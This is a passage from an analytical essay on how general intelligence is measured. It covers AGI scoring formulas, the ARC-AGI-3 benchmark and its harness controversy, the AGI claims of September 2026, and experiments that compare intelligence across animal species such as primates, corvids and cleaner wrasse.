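| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

(Fourati gives GPT-5 an arithmetic mean of 58, though its domain scores in *A Definition of AGI* add up to 57.) GPT-5 is still ahead but no longer looks more than halfway to human level.

GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, which would normally make its geometric mean zero. Fourati gets a mean of 16 by replacing each zero with a millionth of full marks. The result depends heavily on that choice. With a thousandth, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 31, and with a billionth it would be about 8.

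The coherence-based score depends much less on how tiny the number is, but one lucky answer on a memory test could still raise it enough to look like a breakthrough. By a rough calculation, if GPT-5 had scored 1 per cent instead of 0 for storing memories, its coherence-based score would have risen from 24 to about 36, while its ordinary average would have risen by a tenth of a point.

Fourati supports his measure by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored 10 to 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult set of visual puzzles, which is closer to the model's 24 on his measure than to 58. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests aren't in the same units, and an easier or harder set of puzzles would have supported a different average.

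Strict averages also produce strange results for people. A deaf mathematician might score 0 for auditory processing, which would make her geometric mean 0, even though nobody would deny that she has general intelligence. Some gaps matter more than others, and a formula that treats all the domains alike doesn't reflect this.

It also matters whether a system can work around a gap, as people with poor memories do by keeping diaries. Hendrycks and colleagues describe AI workarounds such as feeding a model an enormous amount of text because it can't store what it learned last week. They call these "capability contortions" and argue that they are inefficient and fail on work that takes weeks. That may be right for long projects, but on shorter ones a workaround for memory can help a great deal, as the results of ARC-AGI-3 show.

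### How ARC-AGI-3 measures people

ARC-AGI-3 tests a single ability, learning an unfamiliar game, so it doesn't need weights for different abilities. It continues the series of puzzles that Chollet began as a measure of skill-acquisition efficiency. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games, each played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. A player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but has to work out what these actions do and what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, such as green for "go". The first level of each game works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Only 25 of the games are public. The rest are harder, and the foundation keeps them private so that developers can't train models on them.

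To find out how well people do, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. They got no training and one attempt at each game. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished it.

This is what the foundation means when it says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, not that a typical person can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the public games that add up to 145 wins in 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players won, and in one of those only two of 14 did.

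The scoring rule compares the number of actions that an AI system takes on each level with a human baseline:

level score = (baseline actions ÷ AI's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25 per cent and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. A system that beats the baseline can score up to 115 per cent on a level, which can make up for a slightly worse score on another, but its total can't exceed 100 per cent. Later levels count for more. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's action count on each level as the baseline, then switched to the median player's, partly because one lucky choice could determine the second-best result.

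That median includes only the people who completed the level, so "human-level" on this benchmark means playing every level as efficiently as the typical successful player. Most of the testers would have fallen well short of that.

ARC Prize also chose to square the ratio, to penalise systems that try everything until something works. A system that finishes every level in three times the baseline number of actions therefore scores only 11 per cent. Squaring makes low scores look lower than they would on a simple ratio, and progress in the middle of the scale look faster.

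### From less than 1 per cent to 99.9

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions, so any level it finishes earns at least 4 per cent, even after squaring. Opus 4.6 must therefore have failed to finish nearly all the levels.

The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 and 0.18 per cent respectively and examines the failures in 160 replays. The models often noticed what a key did but not how it helped. They also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris or Pong. Opus 4.7 won the first level of one game with a mistaken theory of what clicking did, then applied the same theory to the second level and made no progress.

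GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September. The best earlier result OpenAI could cite under the same conditions was GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW acknowledges that many reports, including its own, wrongly compared the 7.8 per cent with a different Astra score, 99.9 per cent.

The two figures for Astra come from different harnesses. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's own harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. In OpenAI's harness, Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting, even with its extra reasoning switched off.

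Harnesses can amount to cheating. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few of the public games, and it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another. Most of the relevant intelligence was the researchers' own. OpenAI's harness, by contrast, uses general features that any developer can call and contains no hints about the games.

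The standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats them all alike. There is a good case for using OpenAI's harness to compare Astra with people. Human players had no notepad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a moment before, and nobody would test a person's intelligence by wiping their memory between moves. ARC Prize now reports both results, though it still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness.

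With OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize accepts that Astra surpassed human parity by this measure. But the measure leaves out both money and what a player learned before the game began. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each win. Chollet's formula counts prior knowledge as well as experience, and Astra started with a great deal of it. Joscha Bach, a veteran AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than we do after reading far less.

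ARC Prize said at the launch that even a perfect score would not be proof of AGI, and it maintained that position in September. Its definition of AGI requires a system to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and 135 puzzle games are a small sample of those skills. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the benchmark measures "a very specific part of AGI" and that there may never be a single test for the whole.

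### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further than ARC Prize. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." According to the report that Siegler quotes, when Brockman was asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

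Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, was less guarded. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he wrote that Astra had achieved AGI after training on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Within hours, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Huang may still be right, but Nvidia sells the chips, which is a reason to want a definition of AGI from someone else.

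Since neither man had named a test, the AGI Society assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed. These included Turing's imitation game, the coffee test, an employment test that measures the share of human jobs a machine can do acceptably, and ten tasks from Marcus and Miles Brundage, eight of which a system would have to complete. For some of these tests, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models. Astra's results on newer benchmarks were uneven. It scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level maths problems, but 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench.

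The comparison also depends on which model is meant. Within days of Brockman's remarks, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. Crediting one model with the combined achievements of a company's various models would overstate what that model can do.

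OpenAI's charter provides a harder test than ARC-AGI-3. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, rejected a claim that Claude Opus 4.5 already met this definition. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, considered a definition on which employers would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job, and thought it clearly unmet. Astra is far more capable than the models they had in mind, but its successor still fell short of the standard that Epoch AI sets for its own employees. Results on one organisation's tasks can't show how AI performs across an economy, but they are evidence against the claim that AI already meets the charter's definition.

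### The case that human-level AI is already here

In February 2026, seven months before Astra, *Nature* published the most careful argument that some AI systems were already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. It was a comment by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes much of it and includes a long discussion by other philosophers.

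Chen and his colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but say we can still recognise that people have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't. They argue that we judge other people by conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads to check that they understand, and credit them with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models have provided. They consider it a bias in favour of our own species to demand more of a machine.

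They then try to show that the usual objections would also exclude people, or other minds we would call intelligent. One objection is that models make things up, but people also have false memories. Another is that models have no bodies, but we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. A third is that models learn slowly, but a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain standard plays as well as one who took a single year.

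The philosopher Tim Maudlin replies that a look-up table could in principle give all the right answers without any intelligence. That shows that good answers don't *guarantee* intelligence, but Chen and his colleagues need only the weaker claim that they are good evidence of it. Maudlin's other reply, that how much we can infer from behaviour depends on what else we know, is more troublesome for them. A quick look is enough to identify an apple in a grocer's shop, but not if people have spent years making wax apples. When a person answers a hard question well, we know roughly what kind of mind produced the answer and what else it can probably do. We don't know this about a machine that engineers trained on human answers, so asking for more evidence need not be bias.

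Even so, the evidence has some value. Someone who suspects an apple is wax can cut it open or bite it, and researchers can similarly test models on new kinds of problem. ARC-AGI-3 was one such test, and in February the leading models would almost certainly have failed it. Seven months later, the results on it supported Chen and his colleagues much better than any evidence they had when they wrote.

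Another critic, Daniel Story, argues that the comment is inconsistent because it defines general intelligence by what people can do, then dismisses the demand for a body as human-centred. If some human cognitive tasks involve controlling a body, an alien that communicates only by radio might be intelligent without meeting the definition. Will Conner thinks general intelligence may require forming one's own goals. Chen and his colleagues compare models to the oracle at Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question, but Conner thinks this reply dismisses the objection too quickly.

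The chess example works only for a definition based on skill. Two masters of the same standard are equally good at chess, as Chen and his colleagues say. But someone choosing which of them should take up a new game would want to know that one had taken ten years to reach that standard and the other a single year. On Chollet's definition, that difference is a difference in intelligence, so the reply assumes the definition it was supposed to defend.

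The comment's strongest point is that critics often hold machines to a standard that no individual person meets. This works well against definitions that require expert skill in every field, but less well against someone who points to an ability that nearly everyone has, such as remembering yesterday's conversation. One commenter, David Duffy, compares models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, who can't form new memories, and says he would still call such people generally intelligent. Most of us would probably agree, but we wouldn't expect them to manage on their own in most jobs. A system could therefore be generally intelligent by the comment's standard but not by OpenAI's.

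### Best performance and reliable performance

Companies usually publish the best results they can get. Astra's 99.9 per cent was the highest of six runs with different amounts of reasoning, although the lowest was nearly as good. According to TNW, OpenAI also changed five results in its launch post after publishing it, and for a while the post gave Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) as 2 per cent instead of 4.2. An evaluator at the data company Snorkel AI said that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because settings and grading are still changing.

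A person who can do something can usually do it again, so we can learn a lot about a person from one good result. We may learn less about a model this way, especially if its developers trained it on questions very similar to those in the test. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend rephrasing the questions or asking similar ones.

Asking the same question several times can also show whether a model's mistakes are random or confined to particular questions. Suppose a model has a 97 per cent chance of answering any easy question correctly on each independent try. It would answer a given question correctly five times out of five only 86 per cent of the time. If it instead always failed the same few questions and always answered the rest correctly, repeating the test would make no difference. Both kinds of model could score 97 per cent on a single run, so that score alone isn't enough to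 tell them apart.

People also make careless mistakes, so a fair human baseline would require asking them the same repeated and reworded questions. But anyone who wants to leave a system to work unsupervised needs to know how often it fails, and the best score from several runs doesn't show that.

### Clear from far away

The vagueness of "human-level" did little harm while AI was far below it. Toner compares AGI to a "fuzzy cloud", a spread of related ideas that looks like a single point from a distance. When researchers popularised the term in the early 2000s, they only needed to say that they wanted something broader than a chess program. The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving makes much the same point, that a vague target can seem clear until people reach it and disagree about where it is. Two people driving from Edinburgh to London will agree about the route for hundreds of miles, even if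 one thinks London begins at the ring road and the other at Trafalgar Square.

The ambiguity of "human-level" might have done little harm, even as AI approached that level, if minds fit on a single scale. Toner observes that if AI had progressed smoothly from mouse to chimpanzee to human, it might have met the various definitions at about the same time. Instead, a model surpassed most people at learning new puzzle games, while its successor still fell short of one small organisation's standard for its staff.

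## Whether animal species can be ranked by intelligence

Toner describes a smooth path from mouse to chimpanzee to human, taking for granted that the three belong in that order. Few people would dispute the order. In Western thought, the idea of such a ranking comes from Aristotle, whose ladder of nature, or *scala naturae*, had plants near the bottom and people near the top. "Fish-level" and "dog-level" refer to positions on this ladder.

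### A tree instead of a ladder

In the 1960s the psychologist M. E. Bitterman gave goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys the same kinds of learning problem. In one, the animal learned which of two choices earned food, and then the experimenter repeatedly swapped them. Rats got better at adjusting to the swaps and goldfish didn't, so Bitterman classified the other species' behaviour as "ratlike" or "fishlike". Turtles were ratlike when they chose between places but fishlike when they chose by sight. He wrote of what happens as "we ascend the phyletic scale", meaning the ladder from lower to higher species.

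William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell replied in 1969 that no such scale exists. Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, summarises their argument that evolution is a branching tree, with every living species at the tip of a branch. Goldfish and dogs share an ancestor that lived more than 400 million years ago, and both lineages have been evolving ever since, so a goldfish is not an early version of a dog. Dewey's online psychology textbook points out that a ladder of species suggests a clever cat would think like a monkey, although no monkey is descended from a cat.

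This is a decisive objection to the ladder as a history of intelligence, but it doesn't show that living species can't be ranked. Cheetahs and tortoises can be ranked by speed, even though neither is descended from the other.

For the ladder to be true in both senses, Macphail says, every branch of the tree would have to add the same mental abilities in the same order, with each new ability depending on the earlier ones. A living fish could then show a stage that the ancestors of dogs once passed through. *Anangenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology* still defends a modified ladder, with levels of complexity instead of single rungs. Macphail responds to such proposals that one species might solve more kinds of problem than another, and so reasonably count as more intelligent, even though the two had evolved along quite different paths. Whether any species does so has to be tested by experiment.

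### Macphail's null hypothesis

Macphail, a psychologist at the University of York, surveyed those experiments in 1982 and concluded that nobody had shown any difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates. He proposed that scientists adopt the null hypothesis that no such differences exist, which means assuming this until evidence contradicts it. The hypothesis rules out both qualitative differences, where one species has a mental mechanism that another lacks, and quantitative ones, where two species share a mechanism but one uses it more efficiently. He made an exception for people, who he thought had an inborn device for acquiring language.

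The reasoning behind the claim that a goldfish is as intelligent as a chimpanzee is hard to dismiss, even though the claim sounds absurd. An animal that fails a test may lack intelligence, but it may also be less hungry than the animal it is compared with, see the pictures badly, or have wings where the task needs hands. Bitterman had called such factors contextual variables. Experimenters can't make them equal across species, because it means nothing to say that a fish is exactly as hungry as a rat. They can repeat the test at many levels of hunger to see whether the fish ever succeeds, but they rarely do because it takes so long. Macphail wanted researchers to rule out explanations like eyesight and appetite before concluding that species differ in intelligence, because the former differences are already known to exist and the latter are in dispute.

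One of Bitterman's examples is how rats and goldfish react to disappointment. Rats that had been running down an alley for 256 food pellets suddenly got only 16, and they became slower than rats that had never had more than 16. Goldfish whose reward fell from 40 worms to 4 kept swimming as fast as before. Bitterman inferred that rats form expectations and that fish only connect a stimulus with a response. But he later trained goldfish to approach patterns made of a line on a coloured background, and found that they had connected each line with its colour, which an animal that could only connect stimuli with responses would not have done. Rats also don't always show disappointment. When the sugar solution at the end of a runway gets weaker, they don't become slower than rats that had the weak solution all along, although they do show the effect when experimenters measure their drinking instead.

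Pigeons did much worse than rats in a maze with many arms, where the animal should visit each arm only once. Other researchers then made fairly minor changes to the maze and the training, and their pigeons did as well as the earlier rats.

These cases show that many reports of differences were premature, but failing to find a difference is evidence of equality only if the experiments were good enough to detect one. The hypothesis is also suspiciously hard to disprove. Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, is sympathetic to it but accepts that it may never be proved false, since there could always be one more contextual variable to adjust. Reviewers at the time were harsher. Goldman-Rakic and Preuss called it "merely the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition", which Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021), in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, single out as the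 most scathing remark.

Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, judge that three decades of further experiments have supported about half of what Macphail said. Their clearest example is a matching task. An animal sees a sample picture, then two more, and has to choose the one that matches the sample. If it has grasped the idea of matching, it should do well with pictures it has never seen. Monkeys did well with new pictures, but for years pigeons mostly didn't.

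Pigeons transferred the rule to new pictures about as well as monkeys after two changes to their training. They had to peck the sample 20 times before the choices appeared, which seems to draw their attention to it, and they trained with three pictures instead of two. Three pictures allow 12 layouts, whereas two allow only four, which a pigeon can memorise.

The monkeys had needed neither change, though. Colombo and Scarf think the real difference between species is how carefully an experimenter has to arrange things before an ability shows, not which abilities they have. They think the amount of care required reflects how flexible the animal is. The idea is attractive because it turns Macphail's excuse for failure into something researchers could measure. But the number of adjustments depends on where the experimenter starts. People invent most of these tests, and a test that a person finds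 natural is likely to need less adjusting for a monkey than for a pigeon.

### Pooling the evidence on primates

A single test can misplace a species by being unfair to it, but thirty different tests are unlikely to be unfair to it in the same way. Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson used this idea in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?* (2006) to make the best case for ranking species. They gathered published results from 30 procedures of nine kinds, such as working food off a bent wire, pulling the right one of several crossed strings, and remembering where an experimenter had hidden a treat. The results covered 24 primate genera (groups of closely related species, such as the macaques). Most primates rely on sight and are good with their hands, so the same apparatus is reasonably fair to most of them.

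Their statistical model treats each genus's performance in a procedure as a sum:

performance = general ability + advantage on this kind of task + error

If primates were collections of special talents, the model should have found that some genera had large advantages on particular kinds of task. None of these advantages was statistically significant, and dropping them made no difference to how well the model fitted. With one number per genus, it put 194 of 229 pairs (84.7 per cent) in the right order. The great apes ranked clearly above every other group.

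Deaner and colleagues tested their numbers on the same 229 comparisons they had used to estimate them, so the success rate of 84.7 per cent is less impressive than it looks beside the 50 per cent of a coin toss. They also left out procedures in which the genera didn't differ, which is sensible for finding an order but hides how often there isn't one. Many samples were tiny. In one memory study that ranked 12 genera, seven were represented by a single animal. The order is unclear below the great apes, where the odds that gibbons are better than the monkeys of Africa and Asia were almost exactly even.

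Still, chimpanzees usually did better than macaques on a wide range of problems, which Macphail's hypothesis doesn't predict. Deaner and colleagues call the idea of ranking animals on a one-dimensional scale of intelligence "flawed", and claim only that some primates have one or more abilities that help them in many situations.

Other researchers have counted reports of clever behaviour instead of using apparatus. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates* describes how Reader and Laland searched the literature for reports of primates inventing something, using a tool or learning from one another. They found that species with many reports of one behaviour tended to have many of the others. Three genera, which include chimpanzees, orangutans and capuchin monkeys, accounted for 96 per cent of the cases of tool use, and they still led by a wide margin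 after a correction for how much scientists had studied each species. The method has its own bias, because animals without hands are unlikely to be recorded using tools.

Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, used counts of recorded behaviours such as tool use for 69 primate species. They report that species differ most on the abilities most closely tied to a common factor. They compared five abilities, so this pattern is based on only five data points. The paper also tries to extend contested claims about human racial groups, but records of primate behaviour are not evidence about those claims.

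### Self-control in 36 species

Pooled studies combine experiments that different people ran in different ways. *The comparative science of "self-control"* (Beran, 2015) describes a 2014 study in which Evan MacLean and many colleagues instead gave the same two tests to 567 animals of 36 species.

In the cylinder test, the animal first learns to get food out of an opaque tube by reaching in through the end. The experimenter then swaps the tube for a transparent one. An animal that reaches straight for the food it can see bumps into the wall, which counts as an error. In the other test, A-not-B, the animal gets used to finding food in one container, then watches the experimenter move the food to another. Searching the first container counts as an error.

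The great apes did best. Absolute brain volume best predicted a species' score. Brain size relative to body size did not significantly predict scores across all 36 species. It did predict them among the primates alone, but less strongly than absolute size.

Only seven of the species were birds. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues therefore gave the cylinder test to 5 ravens, 10 jackdaws and 10 New Caledonian crows, all members of the crow family, with ten trials per bird. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016) reports the results, which the table combines with some of MacLean's.

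| Species | Correct (%) | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100 | 368.4 |
| Raven | 100 | 14.5 |
| Orangutan | 99.1 | 377.4 |
| Jackdaw | 97.0 | 5.2 |
| Coyote | 95.0 | 85.2 |
| Gorilla | 94.4 | 490.4 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92.0 | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| Domestic dog | 79.1 | 87.0 |
| Grey wolf | 77.3 | 127.1 |

Ravens matched chimpanzees with a brain about a twenty-fifth of the size, and jackdaws scored slightly higher than gorillas with one about 94 times smaller. The order near the top means little because those scores are almost perfect. The jackdaws made only three mistakes in 100 trials. Coyotes did far better than dogs, although their brains are almost the same size, and that gap is harder to attribute to chance. Still, few people would conclude from it that coyotes are much more intelligent than dogs.

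The test may partly measure familiarity with transparent surfaces. Four of MacLean's bird species improved over the ten trials, perhaps because they were learning that a transparent object can be solid. Kabadayi's birds had been around transparent surfaces since they were young. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* raises a question that is fair to ask about any species that does badly on the test.

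Self-control may not be a single ability. Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, analysed five tasks that researchers had used to test self-control in the same primate species, and found that the tasks fell into two groups. One group contained the A-not-B task and waiting for a larger reward, and the other contained three tasks with barriers and moving food. A species' rank for self-control could therefore depend on which group of tasks an experimenter used.

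### Three ways to measure a brain

Because the tests cause so many problems, an alternative is to rank species by their brains. Ranking them by brain volume, the obvious measure, would put elephants above humans. Larger animals tend to have larger brains, so many researchers use relative size, which is how much larger or smaller an animal's brain is than is typical for its body weight. A third measure is the number of neurons. Kabadayi and colleagues cite evidence that a bigger brain doesn't necessarily contain more neurons, because the relationship between volume and neuron number differs between groups of mammals.

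The measures can easily give different rankings. Suppose two animals have identical brains but one has a much heavier body. They tie on brain volume and neuron count, but the heavier one ranks lower on brain size relative to body size. If a third animal has a brain half as big with neurons packed three times as densely, it ranks last on volume and first on neuron count.

Among the ten bird species with cylinder scores, both absolute and relative brain size predicted performance, and absolute size was the better predictor. But absolute size predicts performance very poorly across birds and apes together. Dunbar and Shultz suspect that the link between brain size and inhibition may hold in primates but not in other mammals or birds. Kabadayi and colleagues suggest that neuron numbers might explain why crows do as well as apes, but they couldn't check this because they had no neuron counts for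 their birds.

Even if one measure predicted every test score, it couldn't replace the tests. Scientists would trust it only because it agreed with the scores, so it would be no better a guide to intelligence than the scores are.

### A fish that beat the apes

The cleaner wrasse, the reef fish in which Aellen and colleagues found no general factor, has produced some of the strangest results in the field. Some of its client fish live nearby and will wait to be cleaned, but visitors swim away if the wrasse doesn't serve them first. Experimenters imitate this with two plates of the same food. If the animal eats from the "visitor" plate first, it can then eat from the "resident" plate too, but if it starts with the resident plate, the experimenter takes the visitor plate away.

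In 2012 Salwiczek and colleagues gave this problem to cleaner wrasse, capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and orangutans. Adult wrasse learned it quickly, while most of the primates were still choosing no better than chance after 100 trials. Young wrasse also failed, which suggests that the adults had learned the rule on the reef, where a cleaner can have more than 2,000 encounters with clients in a day. The result shows that a task based on the life of a fish can reverse the usual ranking of fish and primates, but it doesn't show that wrasse are better than apes at planning meals in general.

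Wrasse can also do tasks with no obvious connection to cleaning. Hotta, Ueno and colleagues (2020), in *Transitive inference in cleaner wrasses (Labroides dimidiatus)*, trained four of them with coloured plates. The fish learned to prefer plate B to A, C to B, D to C and E to D, and then had to choose between B and D, which they had never seen together. On average they chose D in 11 of 12 trials, and three of the four chose it on the first trial. Monkeys, rats, pigeons, crows and paper wasps have also passed similar tests of this kind of inference, which psychologists once considered a hallmark of human reasoning. Either many species can make the inference or they can get the right answer in a simpler way, and in both cases passing does little to distinguish one species from another.

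Tests of delayed gratification change the ranking less. An animal can take a small reward now or wait for a better one, and the experimenter measures how long it will wait. Great apes, crows and parrots tolerate longer delays than most other species tested, according to *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor*. Here too, the score depends on the reward. Goffin's cockatoos will wait for either better food or more food, but are more willing to wait for better food, so experimenters who offer different rewards could reach different conclusions about how patient the birds are.

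### The dispute over mirrors

In a mirror test, researchers mark an animal in a spot it can see only in a mirror, then watch whether it tries to remove the mark. Many scientists take success as evidence of self-awareness. Dogs, cats, pigs, parrots and monkeys have generally failed.

In *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022) injected a small brown mark under the throat skin of 14 cleaner wrasse. All 14 scraped their throats when they had a mirror, and none did without one. Including an earlier experiment, 17 of 18 wrasse (94 per cent) have passed the mirror test, compared with about 40 per cent of 97 chimpanzees, half of six orangutans and 30 per cent of 15 gorillas.

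Gordon Gallup, who invented the mirror test, and James Anderson doubted the earlier wrasse results. They thought the injected mark might itch, so the fish would be responding partly to a feeling in its throat. Kohda and colleagues checked this in several ways. When they injected the mark more deeply into six fish, the fish scraped their throats with or without a mirror, so an itching mark makes fish scrape even without a mirror. Six fish that could see another marked fish through glass never scraped their throats.

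Five of nine wrasse that had never seen a mirror scraped their throats within two hours, which gives the critics some support, because an inexperienced animal should need time to work out that the reflection is its own. These fish scraped later and less often than experienced fish. The result is hard to interpret because the original experiment tested only two inexperienced chimpanzees, for half an hour each.

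The result of a mirror test can depend on the colour of the mark, which is a problem for anyone hoping to rank species by it. Six wrasse received brown, blue and green marks at different times, and all six scraped at the brown mark and none at the others. A brown dot looks like the parasites that wrasse eat, so they have a reason to respond to it, whereas chimpanzees soon lose interest in a spot of dye. The same six fish would score 100 per cent or zero for self-awareness depending on which colour the experimenter chose. A dog that ignores a mark it can't smell may also be indifferent to it. Kohda and colleagues conclude that scientists need to revise either their view of self-awareness in animals or their faith in the test.

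### What a sheet of plastic can do

Small changes to the apparatus can have effects as large as the differences between species. Gingins, Marcadier and colleagues (2018), in *The performance of cleaner wrasse, Labroides dimidiatus, in a reversal learning task*, divided 32 cleaner wrasse into four groups of eight. A small partition separated two plates in the tank, and each fish had to learn whether food was on the left or the right. Those that succeeded then had to learn the opposite side, with up to 100 trials for each task.

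| Set-up | Learned the first side | Learned the opposite side |
|---|---|---|
| Small tank, clear partition, other plate removed after every choice | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Small tank, clear partition, other plate removed only after a wrong choice | 6 of 8 | 0 of 6 |
| Small tank, opaque partition | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Large tank, clear partition | 7 of 8 | 4 of 7 |

The groups learned the first task equally fast. On the second, every fish failed in the unmodified tank, but more than half succeeded when the tank had a sheet of opaque plastic or was 25 centimetres longer. Gingins and colleagues suggest that the longer swim gave the fish more time to decide.

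Deaner and colleagues counted two kinds of primate as different if at least half the animals of one kind passed a test and none of the other kind did. By that rule, the wrasse in the large tank would rank above the wrasse in the small one. Deaner's conclusion still holds because it rests on many procedures and the same apes kept doing best. Most results in which a fish or a bird outperforms an ape lack this safeguard because they rest on one procedure.

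### Rankings with a named ability

The most defensible comparisons test every species on the same ability under the same conditions. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* compares how accurately people, macaques and crows judge the number of items they see. It reports consistent differences between the three, and argues that some other vertebrates can't do such tasks flexibly at all, which would be a qualitative difference of the kind Macphail denied. *Arthropod Intelligence?* mentions another candidate for such a difference. Monkeys and apes learn to categorize pictures faster when the category depends on a single feature than when it is more complicated, because they can attend to that feature alone, but pigeons learn no faster. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, likewise conclude from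 research on birds that species differ in intelligence.

Sometimes a broader ranking is possible. Esther Herrmann and others gave a large set of tasks to children aged two and a half and to chimpanzees with an average age of ten. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that the two groups did about equally well on tasks about the physical world, and that the children did better on social ones. Herrmann's group took this uneven gap as evidence against general intelligence. But since the children were about level in one area and ahead in the other, they rank higher on these tasks however the two areas are weighted. The main worry is that humans ran the social tasks, which may have favored the children.

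Rankings become less secure as the animals become less alike. Two primate species can take the same tests with strings and wires, but few tasks are fair to both a dog and a fish, and the choice of task can decide which ranks higher. On the mirror test, for example, the cleaner wrasse beats the dog. There are also more than 30,000 species of fish, and the cleaner wrasse may be one of the cleverest or merely one of the most studied. Dogs would quite possibly beat nearly all of them on a broad set of fair tests. Until someone assembles such a set, the experiments support only a rough ranking of primates and many separate rankings for single abilities, with different animals at the top.

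## Animal-level benchmarks for AI

Setting "dog-level" intelligence as a target for AI requires ranking minds, but researchers can use experiments from animal research without doing so. A test designed for parrots can show whether a machine keeps track of hidden objects, regardless of how intelligent parrots are overall. Most public arguments about AI and cats are about cat-level intelligence as a target, although these experiments provide better evidence of what a machine can do.

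### Why LeCun starts with cats

At an event marking ten years of Meta's AI research lab in late 2023, LeCun said that "cat-level" or "dog-level" AI was likely to arrive years before human-level AI, OODA Loop reported. He has continued to make similar comparisons, with varying animals. He used a housecat at Columbia University in October 2024 (Currin, *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*, 2024) and a cat again in Seoul a year later (The Financial News, *Current AI Understands the Physical World Less Than a Cat*, 2025). By the summer of 2026, he was using a laboratory rat (Daily Observer, *Beyond ChatGPT*, 2026).

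He accepts that machines are better than cats at some things. In 2023 he acknowledged that AI could pass the American bar exam, according to TheWrap. But he argues that cats and dogs understand the physical world, remember things and plan, all without language. He thinks human intelligence needs these abilities too, so engineers will probably build an animal-level machine before a human-level one.

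In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun argues that current AI systems lack what he calls a world model, which predicts how an action the system is considering would change the present state of the world. A system with a good world model can compare several plans before acting and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal. A cat working out how to reach a high shelf by way of a chair may be doing something like this. In LeCun's view, a pure language model doesn't, because it produces one word after another without searching for the best outcome. He grants that some newer systems generate many candidate answers and pick the best, but he considers this a very primitive kind of search.

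World models are harder to train than language models. A language model can give a probability to every word that might come next, but no model can do this for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun proposes having the system predict a simplified description of the scene that leaves out unpredictable details. If a glass falls off a table, the system should predict that it will break, but not where each splinter will land.

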